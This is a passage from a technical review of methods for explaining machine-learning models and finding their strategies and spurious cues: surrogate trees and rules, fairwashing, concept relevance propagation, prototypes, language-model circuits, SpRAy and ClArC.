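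Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using either the tree or a list of rules. The students had to work out which conditions applied to understand how the forest treated patients on arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% got this right, compared with 65% for the list, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. This is encouraging for using trees to describe clusters, although the students only had to read a tree and didn't have to interpret a strategy map.

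### Hierarchical rules and one-split trees

All branches of a tree have to begin with the same split, even if it is irrelevant to some of the cases. Rules are more flexible because each can have its own conditions, but a long list of them is hard to take in. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, combine the two:

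1. Divide each numerical feature into a few ranges, by default low, medium and high.
2. Train a random forest, usually of 100 trees, to imitate the complex model.
3. Follow each branch from the top and keep the first rule that covers enough cases, has few enough conditions and agrees with the model often enough. The user sets all three limits.
4. Repeatedly select the rule that covers the most cases not yet covered, and stop when no rule would add at least 0.5% of the cases that the full pool covers.
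5. Merge rules that begin with the same conditions into a hierarchy.

Every rule has its own fidelity and coverage, so the analyst can see where the description is weak.

The rules covered nearly all cases on most of the ten test datasets. About 30 rules were usually enough for reasonable coverage, although one dataset with seven classes needed more. Yuan and colleagues report that their rules outperformed surrogate trees in many respects and that 24 volunteers read them very accurately. But step 4 can discard a strategy that applies to fewer than 0.5% of cases, so these rules are better for summarising common behaviour than for finding rare flaws.

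*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who tried the hierarchical rules almost always looked at no more than two conditions at a time. It also criticises StrategyAtlas because the if–else structure of its tree is hard to interpret. DeforestVis instead uses a series of stumps, trees with only one split, that vote on the prediction. The program trains each new stump with more emphasis on the cases that earlier ones got wrong, and gives it a weight of log((1 − e) / e), where e is its error rate. A stump that is wrong 20% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one that is wrong half the time gets zero. Users can add stumps until the fidelity is high enough.

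Stumps are easy to read one at a time, but a weighted vote adds up their separate effects and so cannot represent a switch between rules. For the model that outputs a or b depending on s, no set of stumps can get all eight cases right. The cases 1,1,0 and 0,0,1 have output 1, while 1,0,1 and 0,1,0 have output 0, but the two pairs always have the same total score. A small tree is therefore usually the better choice for finding out how strategies differ.

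### When the tree names the wrong feature

The approach depends on accurate descriptions, and high fidelity does not guarantee them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this with a simple example in *How do I fool you?*. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the model predicts 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the surrogate predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The surrogate has perfect fidelity but uses a feature that the model does not.

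This matters less for a tree that only describes a cluster. If everyone in the cluster is self-employed and files a certain tax form, either condition identifies the members. The error is to conclude that the model treats them differently because of the form. The description can also fail later, for example if the tax office introduces the form for employees.

An analyst can test the feature by changing only its value for some members of the cluster and recomputing their contributions. If the changed cases stay close to the rest of the cluster, the feature alone does not explain why the model treats the cluster differently. The changed cases may be unrealistic, however. Treating closely related columns as one also helps. *Concept Tree* (2019) presents a version of TREPAN that uses concepts, or higher-level representations of the original features. A concept such as "irregular income" could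 replace several columns that might otherwise each be used for the same split.

Correlated features also make trees unstable. Suppose 245 of the 1,000 applicants have no fixed salary, 177 of them in the cluster. Splitting on this feature gives a weighted impurity of 0.143, compared with 0.140 for self-employment. In a slightly different sample of applicants, the salary split could have the lower impurity and come first, and a different first split can change everything below it.

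Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees for the diabetes task and comparing the splits in corresponding positions. With 2,000 synthetic cases per split, two trees had the same feature and threshold in 52% of positions on average. This rose to 67% with 20,000 cases per split. An older method, which generates few cases for the lower splits, reached only 25%.

The analyst can find out which parts of a description are reliable by building trees from many random samples of the cases and counting how often each feature appears near the top. If two features keep replacing each other, reporting both is better. Trees with different splits may still place nearly the same cases in the cluster, so the analyst should also compare which cases each tree places there.

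It also matters which cases the surrogate and the model disagree on. Suppose a surrogate of the whole model has 92% fidelity and the model is wrong about 10% of cases. The surrogate could agree with the model on 98% of the cases the model gets right but only 40% of those it gets wrong, which would make the surrogate almost useless for finding the causes of the model's errors. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rules from neural networks, therefore also measures fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong. The same check is worth making for each strategy cluster.

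### Surrogates that make an unfair model look fair

A dishonest developer can exploit the freedom to choose between surrogates. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated three sets of rules to explain it. They recruited law students familiar with bail decisions and showed each of 41 participants either the model itself or one of the explanations:

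| Shown to the participants | Uses race and gender | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules without any of these | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history only | No | 98.2% | 88% |

Here, "criminal history" means previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The model used neither, but the participants had said both were relevant. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is large. The explanations could leave out race and gender because other features contained much of the same information.

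*Fairwashing* (2019) describes another method besides omitting a feature, in which a company could show an auditor a surrogate that makes fairer decisions than the real model. Suppose the model approves 200 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves 25 fewer men and 25 more women halves the gap and still agrees with the model on 95% of cases. If it agreed on only 90% of cases, the gap could disappear.

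Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested how far this can go on four real datasets, using four kinds of model and several measures of unfairness, such as the gap in approval rates. Logistic regression surrogates could be less than half as unfair as the model while agreeing with it on more than 92% of cases for census incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit-card defaults. The results were similar for people whose data were not used to build the surrogates, so testing a surrogate on new cases would not reliably expose the deception. Some of the surrogates also agreed closely with other models trained for the same task.

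To measure the risk, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest finding the range of unfairness among all surrogates with a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair. If an auditor can run the model, it is simpler to compare its predictions for men and women directly.

The auditor can also ask for more than one description. In another test by Lakkaraju and Bastani, six participants could explore different explanations, including ones that showed how the model treated people of each race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. For a strategy cluster, the auditor can similarly compare the proportions of men and women inside and outside the cluster, even if the tree does not mention gender. Unequal proportions are a reason to investigate whether the model uses gender, though they do not prove that it does.

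### Replacing one complex model with several simple ones

If the complex model applies a simple rule to each strategy cluster, analysts might also be able to replace it with several small models. Suppose a and b in the model with the switch can take any value between 0 and 1. An ordinary tree that predicts a constant in each leaf needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.05 of the model everywhere. A tree with one split on s and a one-feature linear model on each side reproduces it exactly. Hall cites Hu and colleagues, who similarly put linear models in the leaves of a surrogate tree to raise its fidelity.

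The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a small tree that assigns cases to clusters. New cases need this tree because computing their contributions would require the complex model.
2. Fit a simple model to each group that the tree creates.
3. Test the whole system on new cases, comparing it with the complex model and with a single simple model.

Step 2 should fit the simple models to the tree's groups rather than the original clusters, so that they can adapt to the tree's errors. The split on self-employment puts 90 of the 1,000 applicants in the wrong group. If models fitted to the original clusters agree with the complex model on 95% of cases from their own cluster but only 60% of cases from the other, these errors would reduce overall fidelity from 95% to about 92%.

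A complex model can also be trained to be easier to describe. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trains a neural network with a penalty that encourages it to behave like a small tree in each region of the data. On average, the trees matched the networks on 89% of cases. A stronger penalty can bring this close to 100%, but makes the network less accurate. Training was also slower, at 6.6 seconds per pass through the data on one medical task, compared with 2.4 seconds for a standard penalty.

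If the simple models replace the complex one entirely, they need to predict the real outcomes well enough, but their fidelity to the complex model no longer matters, because people can read the rules that make the decisions. It makes sense to train the simple models on the outcomes, since training them on the complex model's predictions would also copy its mistakes. Either way, the analyst can correct one strategy without changing the others, for instance by removing a misleading feature from the model for self-employed applicants. But two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of a split may get very different decisions, so the analyst should compare the simple models' predictions near the boundary.

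A complex model does not always need to be completely replaced. Collaris and colleagues report that data scientists at Achmea used StrategyAtlas to understand a complex model for automatically accepting insurance applications, then used what they learned to improve the production model.

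## Strategies in images, time series, text and games

In a table of insurance applicants, the age column means the same thing for everyone, but a pixel's position has no fixed meaning across photographs. The top left corner may show sky in one and a horse's ear in the next. The same is true of the tenth second of a recording or the tenth word of a review. Comparing contributions position by position can therefore produce misleading groups. The main remedy is to express the contributions in terms that mean the same thing in every case.

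### When the object moves

Suppose a classifier recognises horses by their heads, and SpRAy shrinks each relevance map to a 20 × 20 grid. In one picture the head covers a block of 4 × 4 cells, each with 1/16 of the relevance. If the head is one cell further to the right in the next picture, the two contribution vectors are 0.18 apart. If it is four cells further, the blocks no longer overlap and the distance is 0.35. The distance would also be 0.35 if the classifier relied on an equally large source tag in the corner instead, so it does not distinguish a horse in a different position from a change of strategy.

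The opposite error is to treat different strategies as the same because their relevance maps highlight the same region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows three portraits for which a network estimated the person's age mainly from the eyes. The network relied on large irises for a young child, on the visible white of the eye for someone of about 30, and on wrinkles for someone over 60.

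### Concept relevance propagation

Most image classifiers of this kind are convolutional networks, whose filters each scan the whole image for one pattern, such as fur. A filter writes the strength of its pattern at every position into a grid called a channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a concept and extends LRP in three steps:

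1. Pass the class score back to a chosen layer with LRP. For each channel c, add up the relevance at all positions (p, q) to get R_c = Σ R_(p,q,c).
2. To locate a concept in the image, set the relevance of all other channels in that layer to zero and continue back to the pixels.
3. To find out what the concept is, collect the images in which the channel has the most relevance and show the relevant parts of them.

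The totals from step 1 form a new contribution vector. When the horse's head moves, its relevance moves within the channel, but the channel's total stays roughly the same. LRP's conservation rule still applies, so the totals add up to the class score, at least approximately.

A person still has to name each concept, and step 3 makes this easier than the usual practice of collecting the images that most activate a channel. In one experiment, a classifier recognised a picture of a safe partly by a watermark. The images with the highest activations suggested that the channels involved detected white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the classifier used these channels for written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and found that the watermark had helped but was not decisive.

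One of these channels also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. But the classifier used the same channel to recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. A concept can therefore belong to a sound strategy for one class and a Clever Hans strategy for another, and deleting the channel would damage both strategies.

The researchers also tested whether people can use these explanations. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked online workers whether the border had affected a prediction. Each group of 25 people saw one type of explanation. The CRP group was right 89% of the time when the border mattered and 73% when it didn't. The group using Grad-CAM, the next best method, was right 75% and 53% of the time, and the Integrated Gradients group did little better than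 guessing, at 54% and 50%. The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, and the CRP group found its explanations the least clear. Participants knew which flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show how often people would discover an unknown one.

### PCX: typical and unusual ways to recognise a class

CRP explains one prediction at a time. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group its concept relevances to find strategies. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), works as follows:

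1. Compute the vector of concept relevances, ν, for every training image of a class.
2. Describe the distribution of these vectors as a mixture of bell curves in many dimensions, p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i). Each curve has a centre μ_i, a covariance matrix Σ_i that describes its shape, and a weight λ_i. The weights add up to one.
3. Treat each centre as a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class, and show the training image closest to it.
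4. Assign a new prediction to the curve under which its vector is most likely. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual.

A low value of p(ν) marks a prediction as unusual. For example, the network recognised one flamingo using a slightly atypical strategy. The closest prototype was of flamingos standing in water, but the water contributed more than usual and the red colour contributed less.

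The most useful results came from looking at both typical and unusual cases. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was a Chinese watermark. A search for outliers would have missed this because the flawed strategy was the typical one. Among the cartons that did not fit the prototype, Dreyer and colleagues found a cluster of pictures showing cats in cartons, where features of the cats raised the score for "carton". When they allowed more prototypes, this cluster got its own.

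Other prototypes revealed errors in the data, including tigers labelled as "tiger cat" and buses labelled as "passenger car". A concept for blur was important for recognising Windsor ties, since many of the training pictures had low resolution. This explained why the network treated a blurry picture from an unrelated collection as a typical tie.

The user must choose the number of prototypes. More prototypes made it easier to assign images correctly and detect outliers, but the prototypes varied more between subsets of the data. In another test, the researchers removed the concepts most relevant to an image's nearest prototype and measured how far the class score fell. Using more prototypes did not significantly increase this drop, so more prototypes do not necessarily describe the network more accurately.

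PCX also needs many examples of each strategy. In a layer with 512 channels, each covariance matrix has 131,328 separate entries, but an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points. A strategy that covers 1% of a class would have about 13 images, so looking for it among the outliers is safer than expecting a reliable prototype.

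### Concept explanation clusters

For text, a program can compare contributions by word instead of by position. But "light" is praise in a laptop review and a complaint in a reading lamp review, so a word may have different meanings even when its contributions are similar.

*Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposes context-aware concept explanation clusters, which group cases that have both similar inputs and similar patterns of important features. Here, a concept is a combination of features that people can understand, not a channel in a network.

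*Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden, 2026) applies the method to tables and text and reports that it finds both frequent and rare decision patterns. *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (Haedecke, 2026) describes clusters that focus on a particular product, with smaller clusters for different aspects of it. Clusters of outliers and misclassified cases also exposed weaknesses in the models.

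Clustering the inputs together with the explanations makes the clusters easier to understand but weaker as evidence of separate strategies. A classifier might apply the same rule to camera and book reviews, such as counting words of praise, but the reviews could still form two clusters because they discuss different things. An analyst should therefore also cluster the inputs alone and check which groups appear only when the explanations are included.

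### Maps of contributions and maps of activations

Some well-known maps of neural networks show activations, the outputs of units inside the network, instead of contributions. Early work on programs that play Atari games arranged game situations by the activations they produced, and Activation Atlases do something similar for image classifiers. These maps show what a network represents, which may include information it doesn't use for the decision.

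Suppose the last layer before the score has two units. The first detects fur, the second detects whether a picture was taken outdoors, and the score for "dog" is twice the first activation. A map of activations could separate indoor from outdoor pictures, although this difference doesn't affect the score. On a map of contributions, the second unit's value is always zero, so it no longer separates the two groups.

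Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. The channels' activations on a picture of a remote control were similar in places, but the two for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", the one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had almost no relevance. For pictures of laptops, the pattern was nearly the reverse.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances and activations directly. They fitted eight prototypes to images from eight related classes, such as different cats, and tested how well these separated the classes. The figures here are averages over three networks:

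| Test | Relevances | Highest activations | Mean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images assigned to the right class (%) | 64.7 | 34.4 | 34.2 |
| Detection of images from other classes (50 is chance) | 77.5 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| Similarity of prototypes from different subsets (%) | 92.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

Relevances were much better at the first two tasks, while prototypes made from activations were more stable. The comparison somewhat favours relevances, because a relevance explains the score of a particular class and so contains information about that class. The test also used known classes in place of strategies, so it does not show how well either kind of map separates two strategies within one class.

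Activations do have one logical advantage over contributions. If two cases have identical activations throughout a layer, the later layers cannot treat them differently. Identical contributions don't guarantee that the model used the same rule, as the earlier example of two cases with identical Shapley values showed. An analyst who suspects that a strategy cluster contains several rules could therefore check whether its activations suggest a division, then test that division by running the model on altered cases.

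### Time series: engine noise

*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) adapts the StrategyAtlas approach to time series. Its main example is a set of engine noise recordings that a neural network classifies as normal or abnormal. Each recording has 500 time points and therefore a vector of 500 contributions.

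The system first ranks up to nine explanation methods by changing the time points each method scores as most relevant and measuring how much the network's performance drops. It then makes separate maps of the raw recordings, several transformations of them, the network's activations, and the contributions. One transformation splits each recording into frequencies, whose strengths hardly change if the same sound starts a little later. The contributions are still tied to particular time points, so shifted patterns remain a problem.

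With eight projection methods, the system can produce more than 100 maps. Schlegel and colleagues use several methods because a cluster that appears on many maps is less likely to be an artefact. To limit the number of maps displayed, they score each one by how well it separates the classes, giving more weight to the predicted classes than the true ones. This score helps users find the boundary between normal and abnormal cases but is poorly suited to finding strategies. If the network recognised abnormal engines in two distinct ways, a map could score lower for showing them as two separate clusters.

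On the maps of the engine data, the raw recordings overlapped, the activations formed two partly overlapping clusters that matched the predictions, and the contributions separated the predictions further. The researchers then altered recordings until the prediction changed and plotted them on the same maps. The altered recordings moved from one cluster to the other on the maps of activations and contributions but hardly moved on the map of raw data. This confirms that the gap between the clusters is related to the network's decision, but the analysis does not reveal more than one strategy per class.

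Two signal processing engineers who helped to develop the system tried it on the same data. They first altered a few time points with high relevance, which did not change the prediction for their example, but lowering the values across a whole region did. Lowering the same region did not change the prediction of a more accurate network, which had apparently learned a different pattern. The explanations tended to highlight isolated time points, so without this experiment the engineers might not have noticed that the first network depended on the region.

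### Manoeuvres in a pursuit game

In a game, each case can be a whole sequence of decisions. Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, trained a neural network by trial and reward to chase a target that was often faster than its pursuer and whose position it knew only approximately. The analysis then looked for manoeuvres:

1. Record the outputs of all 702 units in the network's hidden and final layers at each of 500 time steps, which gives 351,000 numbers per game.
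2. Project the games onto a plane with UMAP.
3. Divide the dots into 13 groups with k-means.
4. Watch games from each group and name the manoeuvre.

The groups included head-on approaches and L-shaped manoeuvres, in which the pursuer closes in from the side and then turns sharply towards the target. Both groups consisted entirely of wins. Many groups matched manoeuvres that Allen had already identified by eye from the pursuer's path. A journal article on the study, *Uncovering Strategies and Commitment Through Machine Learning System Introspection* (2023), adds that the successful manoeuvres corresponded to favourable starting conditions.

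The names describe what the pursuer did, but the groups may not be separate strategies. A head-on approach is likely when the target starts in front of the pursuer, and one fixed rule, such as steering towards the expected meeting point, could produce both head-on and L-shaped paths. The example of the 20-year-old and 80-year-old customers has the same problem. One could investigate this by computing how much each of the network's 18 inputs contributes to each change of direction, then checking whether the contributions differ between groups in similar situations.

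The grouping procedure has weaknesses too. K-means grouped games by their positions on the UMAP map, so any distortions in the projection affect the groups. Allen judged that 9 to 14 groups would be reasonable and chose 13 because it separated wins from losses best. With that choice, it is unsurprising that some groups contained only wins. Comparing the vectors also means comparing the games step by step, so the same manoeuvre can look different if it starts later.

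Allen found that a map made only from the pursuer's actions separated wins from losses less well than the map of activations did. This suggests that the activations contain additional information about the outcome. But that information could be the target's position, which the network receives as input, rather than anything about how the network chooses its actions.

### Large vision and language models

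Recent work on large models more often maps what the models represent than how they treat groups of cases. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives every neuron a vector that describes its meaning, so users can search a model for concepts and compare it with other models. A map of these vectors would show neurons rather than cases.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) is closer to a strategy map. CLIP matches images with text descriptions, and the method lists the ten concepts that contribute most to each match. It also groups images by their concepts. In a test on images of the indigo bunting, the concept "a blue-gray body" pointed to the bird 96.7% of the time. This shows that the method located the concept correctly, but not that the groups of images correspond to different strategies. Each explanation of a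 whole class averages over nine images, which could hide a second way of recognising that class.

Very little work groups cases by how a language model treats them, and the existing studies cover narrow tasks. One obstacle is that an answer can contain hundreds of words, each a separate prediction with its own contributions. The studies avoid this problem by using prompts with one correct next word.

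Rai and colleagues, whose clustering of examples by internal connections came up earlier, also show why such grouping is necessary. They mixed addition problems with questions about objects in boxes and extracted a single circuit from the mixture. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer each circuit preserved, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none:

| Circuit found on | Addition | Objects in boxes |
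|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single circuit looks like a good explanation of both tasks, but almost all of its connections came from the two separate circuits. Of the single circuit's connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the boxes circuit. High fidelity on a whole dataset therefore does not show that a model uses only one mechanism.

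*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. In the main task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. The method starts from the components that directly support the answer and works backwards through the attention heads, which determine what information the model takes from earlier words. For each head, it removes the most influential signals from earlier components until the head no longer attends to the word in question. The removed signals become the connections in the circuit, about 154 per prompt in the small model GPT-2.

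The circuits formed clear clusters according to the form of the prompt. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia, another small model, they depended on details of the wording. If the clusters reflected only similarities between the prompts, they should have been the same in both models, so the difference is good evidence that the models work differently. Franco and colleagues also found that the heads received different signals in different clusters. When they repeated the task in four languages, the model reused many components but often sent language-specific signals between them.

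To make the circuits readable, the researchers had a language model describe each signal and checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The descriptions passed this check for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma-2, which is the largest of the three at about two billion parameters. Clusters of circuits may therefore be harder to interpret in larger models, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

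Other projects group a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often connect with a meaning. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does this to reduce the work of labelling a circuit by hand. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by what influences them and what they influence. In a test on questions about the capitals of American states, it sorted the features into 64 groups and scored how well separated the groups were and how accurately they were described. These groups can explain the steps a model takes to reach an answer, but they don't show which questions it answers in the same way.

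*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model the 50 most influential features for a single prompt and has it group them. The model is told not to form groups based on grammar or sentence structure, which makes the result easier to read. But the clusters in GPT-2 were distinguished by the order of the names, so a summary that follows this rule could leave out the features that separate one strategy from another.

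## Judging whether a strategy is valid

After working out how the model treats a group of cases, an analyst still has to decide whether the model should treat them that way. High accuracy is not enough to show that a strategy is valid, because a Clever Hans strategy also gives right answers on data similar to the training data.

### Two conditions for validity

For a strategy to be valid, its cue must still be associated with the right answer where the model will be used, and users there must be permitted to base decisions on that cue.

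Checking the first condition can take specialist knowledge. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a model has to sort into an early stage and a growing stage. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells in the follicle, and size is not a valid criterion. But 776 of the 931 early follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large, so a model that looked only at size would be right 82% of the time, and a cluster of large follicles classified as growing would look sensible to most people.

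Cues can also stop working. Collaris and colleagues mention Google Flu Trends, a model that did well in development but failed to predict flu in practice because later data differed from the test data.

The second condition can fail even if the cue is perfectly reliable. An insurer might find that gender predicts claims and still be forbidden to use it.

The same strategy can be valid in one setting and invalid in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that played a video version of pinball better than people do. Its relevance maps showed that it ignored the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling back and forth over a high-scoring switch. The video game allows this, but a real pinball machine would probably register a tilt after a few strong nudges. An update to the game could also stop the strategy from working.

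Such an update would not change a strategy map of this network, because the map depends only on the model and the cases it shows. The analyst therefore needs to know where people will use the model, and also needs to test whether it relies on the suspected cue, since contributions can be misleading.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used as a benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the small local patterns in each area of an image. The other was a neural network that had first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The scores are average precision, which is 100 if every image of the class ranks above every other image:

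| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 59.99 | 72.12 |

Someone looking for flaws in the older classifier would probably start with dogs and birds, where it does badly. Its score for horses is almost as good as the neural network's, so it gives no cause for concern.

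The two models' relevance maps for the horse photographs, however, had little in common. The neural network relied mainly on the horse and rider, while on some images the older classifier relied mainly on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed picture library. The tag also appeared in the test images, so using it raised the test score, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of use.

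Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the older classifier labelled it a horse only after they added the tag.

These edits are only examples, but a comparison across all the horse photographs in the test set gave a similar result. The older classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it. The tag made little difference for the neural network.

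### Four strategies for recognising a horse

SpRAy separated four strategies in the older classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from inspecting individual maps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known flaw, not that it discovered one. Whether each strategy is valid depends on the intended use:

| Strategy | Is it valid? |
|---|---|
| Horse and rider | Probably, if most horses in the new pictures have riders |
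| Source tag in upright pictures | No, unless all new pictures come from the same sources |
| Hurdles and other riding equipment | Only for pictures from competitions |
| Source tag in wide pictures | No, unless all new pictures come from the same sources |

The hurdles also show why comparing accuracy on pictures with and without a cue is not enough to tell whether a classifier uses it. Both classifiers found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But the neural network's relevance maps highlighted the horses, photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the riders' knees. The hurdles had no relevance. It seems that horses in this pose were easier for the network to recognise, and that hurdles merely tended to appear in the same pictures. Editing the hurdles out of the pictures would test this directly.

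The older classifier had a similar flaw with boats, which it recognised by the water below them. The boats themselves often counted as evidence against the boat class because they hid some of the water. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted an aeroplane. A harbour authority might never notice this problem, but a company that repairs boats in dry docks would immediately.

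### The padding that manual inspection missed

The neural network had its own Clever Hans strategy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected the relevance maps by hand. This case is therefore much stronger evidence for SpRAy than the source tag.

The network accepts only square images. To prepare a photograph, the researchers shrank it until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, the strips were a smooth blue. SpRAy showed unusually large gaps between the smallest eigenvalues for the aeroplane class. On the t-SNE map, a small cluster stood apart, and its relevance maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the images.

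This suggested that the network used smooth edges as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the idea by preparing the aeroplane photographs in other ways, such as filling the strips with a mirror image of the picture or cropping the picture to a square. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Filling the strips with random noise, the opposite of a smooth edge, lowered it most. Filling them with sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, and much less than random colours.

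They then repeated the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Adding smooth strips in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score of these pictures, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Smooth strips had a stronger effect at the top and bottom of about 3,800 wide pictures than at the sides of about 900 upright ones, probably because people who photograph aeroplanes point the camera upwards, which leaves roofs and trees out of the picture. These results are convincing because an explanation drawn from a map of only aeroplane pictures correctly predicted what would happen to other pictures.

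The network did not depend mainly on this cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues also measured how much each classifier relied on the background, using the ratio

μ = average relevance outside the object / average relevance inside the object

where both averages include only pixels with positive relevance. For aeroplanes, the network had a low ratio, so it relied mostly on the aeroplanes themselves. An analyst who saw only this average would have missed the padding strategy. Whether it matters depends again on the use. In a photo archive it may do little harm, but a camera that watches an empty sky could raise many false alarms.

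### Searching a thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can look at the eigenvalues of each one. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore extended SpRAy with a score that shows which classes to inspect first. For each class, they divide the relevance maps into several different numbers of groups. They then measure how far apart the groups lie compared with the spread inside each group, and average the results:

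τ = (1/|K|) Σ R(C)

Here R(C) is the separation of a grouping C, and K is the set of groupings. Any clustering produces groups that differ, so τ is useful mainly for comparing classes.

A simpler search for unusual images does not work well for such cues. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures in another collection, trained a network on them and looked for outliers among its activations. The method detected the marked pictures hardly better than chance. It worked perfectly on a sabotaged dataset, in which the patch appeared on pictures of other things falsely labelled "aeroplane". A Clever Hans cue is harder to detect because it appears alongside the real object, whereas the patch was the only sign of an aeroplane in the mislabelled pictures.

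To test the new score, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they gave 20% of the images of one digit a distinctive colour. They then coloured every test image to see how much the network relied on the colour. The score was high for six digits. For five of them, accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, compared with 98% to 99% on uncoloured ones, so the networks had learned the false cue. For the sixth, the digit 1, the colour caused relatively little confusion despite the high score. For the digit 8, the score was close to zero, but the network often mistook coloured images for an 8. SpRAy can therefore miss even a simple cue that a model uses, such as a colour.

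Anders and colleagues examined VGG-16, a widely used network, on ImageNet. They checked 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. The score was a good guide to which classes contained suspicious cues among the top 20, but little better than chance among the rest, and a low score did not guarantee that a class had none. The researchers decided for themselves what counted as suspicious, so the check is partly subjective.

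The inspection uncovered a wide range of cues:

- watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons
- a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes
- the heads of mannequins wearing stoles
- a puzzle pattern laid over pictures of jigsaw puzzles
- the same computer-drawn laptop lid, with different designs printed on it

The swimming trunks class shows why a person still has to judge the groups. When Anders and colleagues divided this class into 32 groups, the two most distinct groups contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third consisted of bare male upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be used to identify them. A program that deleted the most distinct group would have removed valid examples and kept the pictures of bare upper bodies.

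### Removing a cue from a trained model

One remedy for an invalid strategy is to delete the affected pictures and retrain the model, but this can take a lot of work and may discard useful information. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives. One of them, A-ClArC, adds the cue to pictures of other classes and continues the training, so that the cue no longer indicates any particular class.

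The other, P-ClArC, blocks the cue inside the network without further training. A linear classifier first learns to separate the activations of pictures with the cue from those of pictures without it. This gives a direction v of length one, which represents the cue. An extra layer then replaces each list of activations a with

h(a) = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

where z is the average for pictures without the cue. The layer sets the amount of the cue to the same value for every picture and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if the first of two units represents the cue, then v = (1, 0). With activations of (7, 4) and an average of (2, 3), the result is (2, 4).

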